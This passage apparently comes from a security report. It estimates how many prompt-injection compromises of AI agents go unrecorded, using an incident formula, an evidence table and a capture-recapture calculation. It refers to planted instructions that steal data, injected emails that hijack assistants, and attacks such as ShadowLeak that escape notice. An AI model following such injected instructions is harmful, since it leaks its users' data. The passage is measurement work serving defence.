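An attack enters the public record only if someone attempts it, it succeeds, somebody notices and somebody reports it:

recorded incidents = attempts × success rate × share noticed × share reported.

Suppose a database contains 20 incidents. They could come from 100,000 attempts, of which 1% succeeded, if victims noticed 10% of the successes and reported 20% of the ones they noticed. They could also come from 2,000 attempts with the same success rate, if victims noticed and reported every success. The first case involves 1,000 compromises and the second involves 20.

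There is some evidence for each explanation of the low count. Few planted instructions tried to steal data, which suggests that serious attempts were rare in late 2025, though the keyword search may have missed the most careful ones. ShadowLeak shows how an attack could escape notice. Detection was poor a few years ago, when *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) found that most of 28 organisations lacked the tools to detect and respond to attacks on their machine-learning systems. Companies also have reasons to keep embarrassing incidents quiet, and some of the nine vague answers in the 2022 survey may refer to such incidents.

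Finally, attackers may have easier methods. This is the best-supported explanation for the lack of gradient attacks on classifiers, since older tricks demonstrably still worked. It is less certain for agents. Attackers can still use stolen passwords instead of injecting instructions into an email assistant, but an injected email takes almost no effort to send and may need no action from the victim. The evidence on agents is consistent with a small number of serious attacks so far, but it doesn't rule out a larger number that nobody noticed.

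Different observations would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Few attacks | Decoy agents with public inboxes and ordinary browsing habits meet few hostile instructions |
| Strong defences | Decoys meet many, and attackers compromise unprotected products far more often than protected ones |
| Poor detection | Security teams miss most staged attacks, or old logs reveal compromises that nobody had noticed |
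| Under-reporting | Confidential surveys or compulsory reports produce much higher counts than public databases |
| Cheaper routes | Intruders use stolen passwords even where the agent was easy to hijack, and turn to the agent once passwords stop working |

A company can also estimate how many compromises it has missed by comparing two incomplete lists of them. Suppose a search of its logs finds 40 compromises and customers report 30, with 6 on both lists. The search found 6 of the 30 that customers reported, or 20%. If it found the same share of all compromises, the total is about 40 / 0.2 = 200, of which the company knows about 64. This assumes that being on one list doesn't change a compromise's chance of being on the other. If some attacks hide their traces from both the logs and the customers, that assumption fails and the true total would be higher than 200.
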